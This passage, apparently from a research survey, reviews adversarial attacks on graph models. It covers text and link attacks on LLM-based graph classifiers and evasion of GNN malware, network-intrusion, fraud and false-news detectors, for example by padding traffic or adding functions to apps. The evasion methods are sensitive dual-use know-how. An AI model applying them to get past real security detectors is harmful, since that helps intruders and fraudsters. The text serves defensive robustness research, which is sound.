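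Graphormer, for example, learns one vector for each node degree and one number for each distance between two nodes. For a fractional degree, the attack interpolates, so a degree of 3.4 gets 60% of the vector for 3 and 40% of the vector for 4. For distances, it gives an edge with probability $p$ a length of $1/p$, so an edge with probability 1 has length 1 and an edge with probability 0 is infinitely long. If two nodes are five steps apart, a direct edge with probability 0.25 shortens the distance to 4. A direct edge with probability 0.1 has length 10, so the distance stays at 5.

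Two other models, SAN and GPS, take positions from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. The gradients of eigenvectors are unreliable. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues coincide, so is the choice of eigenvectors. The attack avoids these gradients by estimating how a small change $\delta L$ shifts the originals. For the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with eigenvector $u_i$,

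$$\delta\lambda_i\approx u_i^\top\,\delta L\,u_i,$$

and a similar formula covers the eigenvectors. Where a model restricts attention to existing edges, as SAN and Polynormer do in part, the attack multiplies each term $e^{w_{ij}}$ by the edge's probability. The fifth model, GRIT, uses random-walk probabilities, which accept fractional edges as they are.

Foth and colleagues attacked 50 test graphs per dataset, with four random seeds. The attacks had full access to the model and changed the graph after training. On CLUSTER, a set of synthetic graphs in which each node belongs to one of six groups, the transformers stayed more accurate than the conventional GNNs when few changes to the graph were allowed, but they were also more accurate before the attacks. On Reddit discussion threads, all models declined in much the same way.

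The robustness ranking changed on two datasets of news stories, where each graph shows who retweeted a story and the model predicts whether the story is false. The attacker could only add users from other graphs as retweeters. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, and the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. SAN held up surprisingly well, perhaps partly because the attack on it was weaker. On the Reddit threads, the attack designed for SAN did less damage than one computed on a GCN.

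Transformers also gained more from adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs. Graphormer was among the least robust models at first, but after this training it was far more robust on the news graphs than a GCN trained the same way. Foth and colleagues' explanation is that Graphormer can learn to give harmful nodes less attention, while a GCN's averaging weights are fixed.

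### Language models as graph classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested three systems that feed graph data into a large language model. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a sequence of inputs for the language model. GraphPrompter supplies the node's text and the output of a GNN run on the surrounding graph. GraphTranslator encodes nodes with GraphSAGE. It classified only 24.5% of Cora's papers correctly before any attack, so its accuracy losses on that dataset mean little.

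The attacks on links used a GCN surrogate. TextHoaxer, which attacks the text, replaces a few words with similar ones, guided only by the victim model's predicted labels.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean | Nettack | PR-BCD, global | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LLaGA | 87.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 46.7% |
| Cora | GraphPrompter | 67.7% | 60.5% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| Pubmed | LLaGA | 89.0% | 56.6% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
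| Pubmed | GraphPrompter | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 72.2% |
| Part of Products | LLaGA | 73.1% | 30.2% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Part of Products | GraphPrompter | 80.0% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 59.6% |

*Accuracy after each attack, from Zhang and colleagues.*

LLaGA lost 38 points on Cora to changes computed on a GCN, a model with no language component. GraphPrompter lost almost nothing on Pubmed, probably because it classified the papers from their text and hardly used the links. When a model relies on text in this way, the text becomes a better target than the links.

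Zhang and colleagues conclude that text attacks are the most effective overall, but the comparison favours text attacks because TextHoaxer could query the victim model and the link attacks could not. Zhang and colleagues also describe LLaGA as more resilient to text attacks than GraphPrompter, but under TextHoaxer LLaGA lost more points than GraphPrompter on all three datasets in the table.

Defences had mixed results. Training LLaGA on altered texts raised its accuracy on Cora under the TextHoaxer attack from 46.7% to 67.9%. Adversarial training against link attacks lowered accuracy under Nettack from 50.0% to 47.6% with one method and to 36.5% with another.

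A third kind of test changed the list of possible labels in the prompt. Shuffling the list reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy on a network of computer products from 78.3% to 57.8%, and adding irrelevant labels reduced it to 20.9%. The operator normally writes this list, so the result is better evidence that the model is unreliable than that outsiders could attack it.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack that changes both text and links. With text features based on word frequencies, it reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy from 85.0% to 54.7% and GIN's from 85.9% to 63.0%. Changing only the links reduced accuracy to 76.4% for GraphSAGE and 77.0% for GIN, so the two models had similar accuracy until the attack changed both text and links.

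### Mixed and changing graphs

A heterogeneous GNN handles graphs with several types of nodes and edges, usually with separate weights for each type. An attacker who adds an edge therefore has to choose its type as well as the two nodes it connects, and many combinations make no sense, such as a payment from one device to another. A temporal GNN also uses the time of each event. An attacker can add new events but usually can't change old ones, and the order in which events are added may matter.

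There is little research on attacks against models of heterogeneous or changing graphs. Of the 170 attack entries that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, six concern models of changing graphs or of measurements over time, and one names a heterogeneous network as its target. None concerns a graph foundation model, which trains on many graphs so that it can work on new ones, but the list ends in 2023. It is doubtful that results from a GCN that treats every edge alike apply to any of these models, because such a GCN leaves out the types and times that an attacker would have to work with.

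### When a GCN is a good stand-in

Wu, Cui and colleagues measured how well an attack transfers from one model to another by comparing it with an attack made for the target itself:

$$\text{ATR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}.$$

If the attack made for a model leaves it with 60% accuracy and a transferred one leaves it with 66%, the rate is 0.1. Lower values mean better transfer. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges, attacks computed on GAT transferred best, and those computed on the other models generally transferred poorly. Transferred attacks harmed the GCN easily, while GAT and APPNP were the hardest to harm. These results suggest that the GCN is a convenient surrogate but not the strongest one, and that its accuracy losses under transferred attacks tend to overstate those of other conventional GNNs.

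An attack computed on one model works well against another when the same edges would mislead almost any model. On CLUSTER, only one node in each group has a visible label, and Foth and colleagues found that most of the changes involved those nodes. Attacks computed on a GCN were strong against every transformer on this dataset. On the news graphs, they were usually much weaker than adaptive attacks, which could exploit the transformers' positional encodings, a component that a GCN does not have. Attacks computed on one transformer transferred to another better than attacks computed on a GCN did, and were sometimes the strongest of all.

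This makes a GCN surrogate more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. If its attack succeeds, as it did against LLaGA, the victim is vulnerable even to someone without access to it. If the attack fails, the victim may be robust, or the attack may have missed what the victim depends on. GraphPrompter's results on Pubmed could mean either, because Zhang and colleagues did not compute a link attack on GraphPrompter itself. Foth and colleagues suggest running attacks from several existing transformers as a "unit test" of a new one before designing an adaptive attack, which is harder.

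## Experiments on malware and intrusion detectors

Malware authors and intruders can't edit a detector's graph directly, the way researchers edit Cora's, because the detector builds it internally from a program, network traffic or a computer's logs. They have to change one of those inputs and accept whatever graph results.

### How programs, traffic and logs become graphs

*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) describes three kinds of graph that malware detectors build from programs. In a function call graph, each node is a function, and each edge runs from a function to one that it calls. A control-flow graph is more detailed. Its nodes are blocks of instructions, and its edges are the possible paths from one block to the next. A system call dependency graph has a node for each request the program makes to the operating system, and an edge where one request depends on data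 from another.

The Mal2GCN paper proposes a detector that classifies Windows programs by their call graphs. The detector describes each function by how often that function uses 500 selected library functions and 500 selected text strings. A two-layer GCN processes the graph, and a small neural network uses the average of the GCN's outputs over all functions to classify the program as malware or not.

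Network intrusion detectors start from flow records, which give the duration, number of bytes and similar figures for each connection between two endpoints. In a flow graph, the endpoints are nodes and the flows are edges, so the detector classifies edges. In a line graph, each flow is a node and an edge joins two flows that share an endpoint, so the task becomes ordinary node classification.

Detectors that protect a single computer often use a provenance graph, which *ORTHRUS* (2025) defines as a structured representation of the history of operating system activities. The graph's nodes are typically processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events, such as a process writing to a file.

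### Working back from a graph to a program

Let $\phi$ be the procedure that turns a program $p$ into a graph or a list of features. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{p'\in T(p)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(\phi(p')),\,y\big),$$

where $T(p)$ is the set of programs that the attacker can make from $p$ without losing what $p$ does. In the citation experiments, a budget defines the permitted graphs. Here the problem-space constraints define them.

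Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply four such constraints to network traffic:

- The attacker can make only changes that are available in practice. An intruder can send extra traffic but can't delete flows that the network has already recorded.
- The attack must still work. Extra traffic meets this condition easily because it leaves the malicious flows as they were.
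- The additions must look plausible to a person who inspects them.
- The changes must survive any processing before the model. For example, many networks reject packets with a forged source address.

For software, the hard part is turning an adversarial graph or feature list back into a program. Zhao (2025), in *Defending Against Stealthy Mobile Malware*, points out that the function $\phi$, which maps programs to features, is neither injective nor surjective, so different programs can produce the same features and some features correspond to no program. Changing one feature also tends to change others. MaMaDroid, an Android malware detector, groups functions into families and calculates the share of each family's calls that goes to each family. If six of ten calls from one family go to a second family, that feature is 0.6. To reduce it to 0.3 by adding code, an attacker must add ten calls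 from the first family to other families, which changes other features too.

### Altering Android apps

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection*, avoid this difficulty by allowing only graph changes that have an equivalent change in the app. Their attack, HRAT, can add a function, delete one, add a call, or route a call through a third function. It can delete a function because the function's code can move into the functions that called it. Android's own functions are off limits. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the type of change, and gradients determine where to make it. The agent gains a point when the detector's answer flips, and otherwise loses a point for each node or edge changed.

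The experiments tested attacks on MaMaDroid, Malscan, and Malscan combined with APIGraph. Malscan measures how central certain sensitive functions are in an app's call graph, and APIGraph treats library functions with similar purposes as one. Each detector gives an app the label of the most similar app in its training set, and none of them is a GNN.

| Detector | Attack | Altered graphs that evade | Of these, apps rebuilt | Of these, apps that evade | Average changes |
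|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malscan | HRAT | 94.2% | 96.7% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Malscan with APIGraph | HRAT | 99.6% | 98.9% | 100% | 1.6 |
| MaMaDroid | HRAT | 99.9% | 95.0% | 100% | 34.6 |
| MaMaDroid | AndroidHIV | 96.0% | 87.6% | 37.7% | not given |

*Results on malware newer than the detectors' training data, from Zhao. HRAT could make up to 500 changes per app.*

AndroidHIV, an earlier attack that Zhao reimplemented, first computes the best features and then adds code to approximate them. Judged on features alone, AndroidHIV and HRAT were almost equally effective, but the approximation lowers AndroidHIV's success rate with rebuilt apps. Multiplying the three percentages gives the share of malware that each attack turned into rebuilt apps that evaded MaMaDroid, which was 32% for AndroidHIV and 95% for HRAT.

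By definition, the 100% figures count only apps that still run, but a closer check suggests they are slightly too high. Zhao tested 40 altered apps. In 35 of them, every altered function could be triggered by hand, and 33 of these apps behaved like the originals while two crashed. The other five were heavily obfuscated. An automatic testing tool reached only about a quarter of their altered functions and found no differences in those.

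HRAT's success also depends on the classifier. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, an app evades detection if the training app most similar to it is harmless. When Zhao replaced this rule with gradient-boosted decision trees, only 14% to 16% of the altered apps still evaded Malscan, although 97% still evaded the version with APIGraph. HRAT had altered these apps to fool the original classifier, so an attack designed for the trees might do better. HRAT also measures distances to the detector's training apps, which few outsiders would have. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has incomplete information about the detector's features.

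### Generated graphs

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues attacked a GNN in *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (preprint, December 2025), but they altered only graphs. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) had already described a generator for this kind of attack.

The detector is a three-layer GraphSAGE model. Each node is one of 7,000 selected functions, and an edge joins two that an app uses within the same block of code. The attack, VGAE-MalGAN, trains two networks together. One is a substitute that learns to imitate the detector from its answers, and the other is a generator that proposes new graphs to fool the substitute. If $A$ is the malware's original graph and $A_{\text{gen}}$ the generator's proposal, the altered graph is

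$$\hat A=(A_{\text{gen}}\wedge O)\vee A,$$

where $O$ contains every edge that occurs in at least one training app. The "and" removes edges that no known app has, and the "or" restores all the malware's own edges. The attack can therefore only add nodes and edges.

| Attacker and detector | CICMalDroid, before | CICMalDroid, after | Drebin, before | Drebin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data, GraphSAGE substitute | 97.2% | 11.3% | 79.9% | 52.5% |
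| All training data, GCN substitute | 97.2% | 15.4% | 79.9% | 55.2% |
| 30% of the data, GraphSAGE substitute | 97.2% | 30.1% | 79.9% | 60.3% |
| Detector also uses permissions and intents | 98.6% | 47.7% | 91.1% | 65.6% |

*Share of malware detected in two collections of Android apps, from Yumlembam and colleagues.*

The GCN substitute worked almost as well as one with the victim's own architecture. In the last row, the detector also uses the permissions that an app requests and its declared "intents", which are messages that start actions in Android. This information from outside the graph limited the damage. *Breaking the structure of MaMaDroid* (2023) reports a similar benefit. Three attacks on control-flow graphs lowered the detection rate of most models below 10%, but a version that combined the graph with other app features still detected about 80%.

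Yumlembam and colleagues write that their attack preserves the malware's original semantics, but they show only that the altered graph still contains the original one. They did not build or run any altered apps, and it may be impossible to add an edge from another app without side effects. The attack also has no fixed limit on changes to the graph. During training, each malware graph first receives half the nodes and edges of a random harmless app. AndroidHIV was less successful with working apps than with features alone, which is a reason to expect lower success rates in practice here too.

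Retraining on the generated graphs brought detection back to 96.4% on CICMalDroid, but on Drebin detection reached only 71.0%, lower than before any attack. The paper reports no new attack on the retrained detectors.

### A detector that additions can't fool

Malware authors can add code more easily than they can remove it, so a defender can try to build a detector whose malware score never falls when someone adds code. Kargarnovin and colleagues do this by training Mal2GCN with non-negative weights. The features are counts, so an extra library call or text string inside an existing function can't lower the score. The researchers tested the detector by injecting harmless-looking code into malware source code, and report that it was robust to this.

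However, with non-negative weights alone, new functions can still lower Mal2GCN's score, because it averages over all functions. For example, if two functions have scores of 6 and 0, adding a third with a score of 0 lowers the average from 3 to 2. The guarantee from non-negative weights also does not cover changes that remove functions from the graph, such as HRAT's deletions.

### Adding traffic to a network

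Venturi and colleagues assume that an intruder already controls at least one machine inside a company's network. The intruder suspects that a GNN monitors the traffic, but has no access to the detector or to the equipment that records flows. The experiments used two inductive detectors, E-GraphSAGE on flow graphs and LineGraphSAGE on line graphs, with a separate model for each of 13 attack types. The traffic came from CTU-13, which contains traffic from botnets (groups of infected computers under remote control), and ToN-IoT, which contains several kinds of attack on connected devices.

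Venturi and colleagues first changed the features of malicious flows, raising duration, bytes and packets by fixed amounts of up to 1,024. On CTU-13, this cut the average detection rate of a random forest, a conventional classifier that processes each flow separately, to around 10%. The two GNNs' detection rates fell very little. The comparison favours the GNNs somewhat, because the feature changes come from an earlier attack on conventional detectors. It doesn't show how well the GNNs would detect flows with feature changes computed to fool them.

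Structural changes had the opposite effect. When each compromised endpoint sent one additional ordinary flow to a random destination, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the botnet traffic. LineGraphSAGE withstood more added flows, but in most cases it detected less than half of the malicious flows once the attacker added more than five ordinary ones per endpoint. This attack wouldn't affect a detector that judges each flow separately, because the malicious flows don't change. If an operator ran both kinds of detector, an intruder would have to change the flows' features as well as the graph's structure to evade them.

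The design of E-GraphSAGE probably explains its weakness. It represents each endpoint by combining the features of the endpoint's flows, then classifies a flow from the representations of its two endpoints. A flow's features reach the classifier only after the model mixes them with those of other flows. If an endpoint has one malicious flow with value +1, one ordinary flow with value −1 reduces the average to zero. LineGraphSAGE, like GraphSAGE, keeps each flow's own features separate from those of its neighbours.

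The number of flows per endpoint affects detection for the same reason. In the test data for Menti, one of the botnets, 201 compromised endpoints account for 204 malicious flows, or about one each, so one ordinary flow is enough to balance the malicious one. In the data for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, 202 endpoints account for 4,630 malicious flows, or about 23 each, and even 20 added flows per endpoint had no visible effect on detection. This matches the theory for citation networks, where nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack.

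Connecting to new endpoints outside the original graph was less effective. Against E-GraphSAGE, the damage became consistent only with 100 or more new endpoints that each received at least five flows. LineGraphSAGE mostly withstood even 1,000 new endpoints.

When compromised endpoints sent extra flows that were malicious rather than ordinary, detection usually fell at first. For the botnets Neris and Menti, and for code injection, password cracking and cross-site scripting, detection then rose again as the number of added flows grew. Venturi and colleagues conclude that so many malicious flows form a pattern that the detector recognises. Distributed denial-of-service attacks, which use many machines at once, already have such a pattern, and extra malicious flows barely affected their detection.

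All these attacks choose destinations at random. In *GIANT*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that testing with random changes underestimates a real adversary, and that many other studies assume the attacker has too much access to the network. Their attack also adds flows and leaves existing traffic unchanged, but it chooses the endpoints first and then optimises the features of the new flows. It doesn't need to know how the detector builds its graph, because it works on its own hypothetical line graph. They report that the attack was effective on two public datasets, covering connected devices and cloud services, and that it transferred between detectors.

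### Training an intrusion detector on altered traffic

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, present a defence against the random additions. The paper, the accepted manuscript of a 2025 conference paper, went online in August 2026. The team trains E-GraphSAGE on clean traffic for 100 rounds, then for another 100 with extra copies of ordinary flows, each moved to two endpoints that have very few connections. The number of copies increases in stages so that they don't overwhelm the model early on.

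The largest reported improvement was in the Menti test with added ordinary traffic, where the average detection rate rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. This average must exclude the clean graph, because the original detector found every malicious flow there. Detection also improved substantially for the botnets Rbot and Murlo, distributed denial-of-service attacks and password cracking, but no model achieved perfect detection under attack.

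The defence slightly improved detection on clean traffic. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious flows detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. This suggests that the original weakness came partly from a gap in the training data, which may have included few examples of endpoints with unusual mixtures of traffic.

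Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples. Their training examples are misplaced ordinary flows, the same kind of flow that the most damaging test attack adds. They tested neither an adaptive attack nor one that optimises its flows as GIANT does.

### Imitating normal activity on a computer

In a mimicry attack, an intruder surrounds malicious actions with activity that looks normal. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that this old technique still works against detectors based on provenance graphs, and traced the weakness to design choices that many of these detectors share. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, the attacks evaded every detector in the study without changing what the intruder achieved. The review adds that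 hand-written rules are also vulnerable, because small changes to a command are enough to evade many publicly available ones.

*ProvAgent* (2026) describes StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector as highly vulnerable. None of the three is a GNN, but like GNNs, they compress many events into a summary that extra events can dilute. If 10 of 100 events are unusual, adding 900 ordinary events reduces the share of unusual events from 10% to 1%, although all ten are still in the log.

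Newer detectors resist the same attack better. ProvAgent learns what behaviour is normal for each kind of process, so ordinary activity in the wrong process can make that process look more suspicious. Its detection remained stable when its developers replayed the attack with Goyal and colleagues' released code. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) presents a detector that scores individual nodes and edges, and reports that 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage edges reduced the overall score only modestly. *MirGuard* (2025) trains on altered versions of each graph and reports a drop of less than 10% in a standard measure of detection quality.

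Replaying an attack designed for older detectors is a weak test of a new detector. An intruder who knew that ProvAgent compares a process with others of its kind could choose camouflage to suit that process.

Mimicry leaves the logs accurate. An intruder who can delete or falsify log entries is a greater threat, because the graph then no longer describes what happened on the computer. *SoK* observes that most detectors of this kind are designed on the assumption that intruders cannot do this.

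### How the budgets compare

HRAT made an average of 5.6 changes against Malscan, close to the six that Nettack's usual budget allows for an average Cora paper. But HRAT's limit of 500 changes per app is far higher than that budget, and 5,000 camouflage edges is almost the total number of links in Cora.

In the network experiments, a budget of one flow per compromised endpoint adds 13,755 flows for the Neris botnet, because each combination of address and port counts as a separate endpoint. Across the 13 attack types, the added flows make up 0.2% to 4.6% of the edges in the test graph, or twice that if the graph stores each flow in both directions. Global attacks on citation networks often change 1% to 5% of edges. Random changes of that size did little harm to a GCN on Cora-ML, but adding random ordinary traffic hid most of the botnet flows from E-GraphSAGE.

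On a citation network, the limit on the number of changes is meant to keep the attack unnoticed. For malware, the main limit is whether the program still works, because a malware author can easily add code and few users would notice it. An intruder can also easily add network connections, though an operator can count them. A certificate that covers three deleted edges would therefore give a malware detector little protection against someone who can add hundreds of functions.

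### Old data and simulated traffic

The apps in the main HRAT experiments date from 2011 to 2018. Drebin and CTU-13 both come from papers published in 2014. Age affects the results because detectors are easier to evade with malware newer than their training data. HRAT's altered graphs evaded MaMaDroid for 71.4% of malware from the same period as the training data and 99.9% of malware from a later period. A company that retrains its detector regularly might do better than these experiments suggest. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) offers a newer collection of call graphs for malware classification, which could be used to test whether the attacks work equally well on recent programs.

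The network attacks also took place only in files. Venturi and colleagues copied ordinary flow records and replaced the source address and port with those of a compromised endpoint. No machine sent the traffic, so no firewall could block it and no administrator could react. A computer normally uses a new port for each outgoing connection, which would create a new endpoint in the graph instead of adding a flow to an existing one. An intruder with full control of the machine can choose the port, but the experiments don't show how well the attack works if the intruder doesn't do this.

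The mix of traffic is also artificial. Both network studies report ten ordinary flows for every malicious one in their data. Malicious traffic is probably much rarer in most company networks, so a detector there would need a much stricter threshold for raising alarms. This could lower its detection rate even without an adversarial attack.

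## Experiments on detectors of fraud, fake accounts and false news

A social network that contains fake accounts is similar in form to the Cora citation graph, but a fraudster controls only some of the nodes and must spend money or time, or risk exposure, to make each connection. The fraudster also wants a wrong label only as a way to get money or an audience.

*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (2026) turns these conditions into a budget for graphs with several kinds of link. A fraudulent node may add $b_r$ links of kind $r$ at a price of $c_r^+$ each and cut $k_r$ links to accomplices at a price of $c_r^-$ each, as long as

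$$\sum_r\big(c_r^+\,b_r+c_r^-\,k_r\big)\le B.$$

Only the prices relative to the budget $B$ matter, since doubling every price and the budget has no effect. The paper also defines a "trust trap", where a detector on clean data beats the same model without the graph, but under attack does no better than that model. For example, if links raise the share of fraud detected from 80% to 90%, but an attack on them lowers it to 75%, the operator would have been safer ignoring the links.

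### Fake accounts and the price of an edge

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, gave edges different prices in an early experiment on fake accounts. Their main victim was not a GNN but a simpler method, linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), which spreads suspicion along edges. Each account $u$ gets a score

$$p_u=q_u+w\sum_{v\in N(u)}p_v,$$

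where $q_u$ is positive for known fake accounts, negative for known genuine ones and zero for the rest, and $w$ is a fixed weight. An account with a negative final score counts as genuine.

The attack looks for the edge changes that require the least effort while making every target account's score negative, with at most 20 changes per target. Like the projected gradient attack on GCNs, it lets edges take fractional values. It alternates between updating the scores and adjusting the edges.

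In the most realistic of three cost schemes, changing a link between two fake accounts costs 1. Changing a link between a fake account and a genuine one costs 10 if the genuine account is among 100 that the attacker has already compromised, and 100 otherwise.

| Graph | Average links per node | Random changes | Attack, every edge costs 1 | Attack, edges cost 1, 10 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 11 | 6% | 100% | 89% |
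| Epinions | 21 | 3% | 98% | 92% |
| Twitter | 25 | 2% | 85% | 82% |
| Facebook | 44 | 4% | 78% | 60% |

*Share of 100 randomly chosen fake accounts that LinLBP missed, from Wang and Gong. It missed none before the attack.*

Only the Twitter graph, with 21 million users, contains actual fake accounts, namely those that Twitter had suspended. For each of the other three graphs, the researchers copied the genuine network, labelled the copy fake, and joined the copy to the original with 10,000 random edges.

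Unequal prices did little to protect the detector on Twitter, because the attack could mostly avoid expensive edges. It made 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550, an average of 14.3 each, so at most about 13% of them could have cost 100. The attack was designed to keep the total cost low but had no fixed budget, and Wang and Gong stress that the prices are only illustrative. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fraudster would make a profit.

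The attacker needed little inside knowledge. On Epinions, LinLBP still missed 88% of the targets when the attacker assumed an edge weight of 0.5 instead of the true 0.01. An attacker who knew only a connected group made up of a fifth of the genuine accounts did almost as well as one who knew them all.

The changes also worked against GNNs, though less well. When the targets on the Facebook graph were a connected group of fake accounts, LinLBP missed 94% of them. On the same altered graph, a GCN missed 54%, up from 5% before the attack. Nettack's changes made the GCN miss 64% of the fake accounts, but LinLBP only 22%.

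### Review spam measured in revenue

A spammer who posts fake reviews wants to increase a business's sales, and some reviews do more for sales than others. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measured damage as revenue, using a formula from earlier research on the review site Yelp:

$$f(v)=0.035\,(\bar g_v-\bar g)+0.036\,\bar g_v^{\text{elite}}+1.$$

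Here $\bar g_v$ is the average rating of business $v$, $\bar g$ is the average over all businesses, and $\bar g_v^{\text{elite}}$ is $v$'s average rating from "elite" reviewers, whose reviews Yelp displays more prominently. The 1 stands for baseline revenue. The damage is the rise in $f(v)$ that remains after the detector removes the reviews it ranks as most suspicious.

This measure can give very different results from recall, the share of fake reviews that a detector catches. Suppose a business has 100 reviews averaging 4 stars, including five from elite accounts that also average 4. A spammer adds 20 five-star reviews from new accounts and five from elite accounts. A detector that catches only the 20 reviews from new accounts has a recall of 80%, but the elite average still rises to 4.5 and revenue rises by about 0.020. Catching only the five elite reviews instead gives a recall of 20%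 but limits the rise in revenue to about 0.006.

Dou and colleagues tested five detectors, none of them a GNN, on three sets of Yelp reviews. For most detectors, raising recall from 0 to 80% hardly reduced the spammers' gain. On the smallest dataset, the spammer posted 450 five-star reviews for 30 businesses. The total gain was between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the detector, when the spammer used 450 new accounts, and usually about 4.9 when the spammer used 100 elite accounts.

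The formula probably exaggerates this gap. A total gain of 4.9 across 30 businesses is 0.163 per business. If the fake reviews raised the overall averages as much as they did in the attack with new accounts, the elite averages must have risen by about four stars each to account for the rest. Ratings run from one to five, so such a rise is plausible only if the calculation gave businesses without elite reviews an elite average of zero, which would make the first elite review count as a jump from zero to five stars.

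The detector Fraudar looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and businesses. It cut the spammer's gain to 1.4 when the spammer chose elite accounts to evade a different detector, but the gain returned to 4.9 when the spammer chose them at random. A spammer who can find out which detector is in use can therefore switch to a method that works against it.

Nash-Detect, the defence in the paper, combines the five detectors. It adjusts their weights over 50 rounds against a simulated spammer who keeps shifting towards the most profitable attacks. In tests with new spam accounts, the spammer gained less on average against Nash-Detect than against any single detector on two of the three datasets. Fraudar alone did better on the third, where the test accounts had posted more reviews and so formed denser groups. The spammer in these tests chose only from the five attacks used in training.

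### Fraud gangs

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* presents MonTi, which adds several nodes at once to hide a group of fraudsters. The experiments used news stories linked by the users who tweeted them, Yelp reviews, and medical insurance claims from an unnamed company. They tested the attack on ordinary GNNs and on three built for fraud detection: CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which learn which neighbours to use, and GAGA, which combines neighbours in groups.

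| Detector | News, before | News, after | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | Insurance, before | Insurance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 88.4% | 29.8% | 55.6% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% | 89.4% | 59.1% | 94.2% | 16.2% | 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% | 41.3% | 28.0% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 27.3% |

*Share of fraudulent items missed before and after MonTi added nodes computed on a GCN, from *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*.*

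Specialised designs helped most on the insurance data, where an ordinary GCN missed 99.5% of the fraudulent claims after the attack. On the review data, the GCN already missed 87.1% before the attack and 92.2% after it, so the rise shows little about its robustness.

The paper reports that large gangs are the greater threat. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 55.0% to 98.7% for news groups that had more than 1,000 nodes including their neighbours, but only from 48.0% to 58.7% for groups of up to ten. But the attacker could add more nodes for larger groups and only one for the smallest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the number of added nodes.

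MonTi also chooses each new node's links freely. On a review site, however, two reviews may be linked because the same user wrote them, so a spammer who posts from a different account changes all of those links at once. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* includes such changes in its attack model.

### Payments that have to be valid

On a blockchain, a public ledger of payments, a fraudster can't edit an account's features directly. To change an account's average payment, for example, the fraudster has to send more payments, each correctly signed and paid for. In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) built an attack on GNN fraud detectors that works within this limit, known as a problem-space constraint. The attack uses the detector's gradients to choose transactions, then turns them into features with the detector's own procedure. When several accounts work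 together, it concentrates on the ones that are hardest to hide.

The researchers tested seven GNN architectures on 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 Ethereum addresses. GATv2, a version of the graph attention network, did worst. The attack succeeded in 78.4% of cases with only two or three transactions, at a cost the researchers describe as negligible relative to the proceeds of fraud.

GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of attacks and also detected accurately, with an F1 score of 0.905. Frankart and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE's decisions are more stable because it samples neighbours, but a better explanation may be that it processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours' features. Training on attacked data improved robustness by up to 53.6% for models that learn how to combine information from neighbours, but made sampling-based models less robust.

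### Sharing true stories to hide a false one

Some false-news detectors use a graph that links each story to the users who shared it. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who controls some of these users. The attacker can make them share more stories but can't remove past shares, because the platform may keep a record of those.

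The experiments used Twitter data on stories checked by two sites, Politifact and GossipCop. Real users stood in for three kinds of account:

- **Bots** had shared only one story. They are cheap, so the attacker had 100 of them for Politifact and 1,000 for GossipCop, each able to share one more story.
- **Cyborgs**, accounts run partly by people and partly by software, had shared more than ten stories. The attacker had 50 or 500, with three new shares each.
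- **Crowd workers**, people paid to take part, had shared more than 20 stories, all of them true. The attacker had 20 or 100, with five new shares each.

The main test used an indirect attack, in which accounts that had already shared a false story shared other stories to make the false story's neighbours look more trustworthy. A separate reinforcement-learning agent controlled each of the three kinds of account, and all the agents received the same reward when the detector's classification changed.

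| Accounts used | Politifact, GAT | Politifact, GCN | Politifact, GraphSAGE | GossipCop, GAT | GossipCop, GCN | GossipCop, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 14% | 45% | 13% | 6% | 28% | 25% |
| Bots | 17% | 82% | 16% | 14% | 45% | 23% |
| Cyborgs | 15% | 91% | 18% | 18% | 52% | 32% |
| Crowd workers | 8% | 86% | 13% | 16% | 42% | 28% |
| All three | 33% | 92% | 28% | 21% | 64% | 36% |

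*Share of false stories classified as true after the indirect attack, from Wang, Dou and colleagues.*

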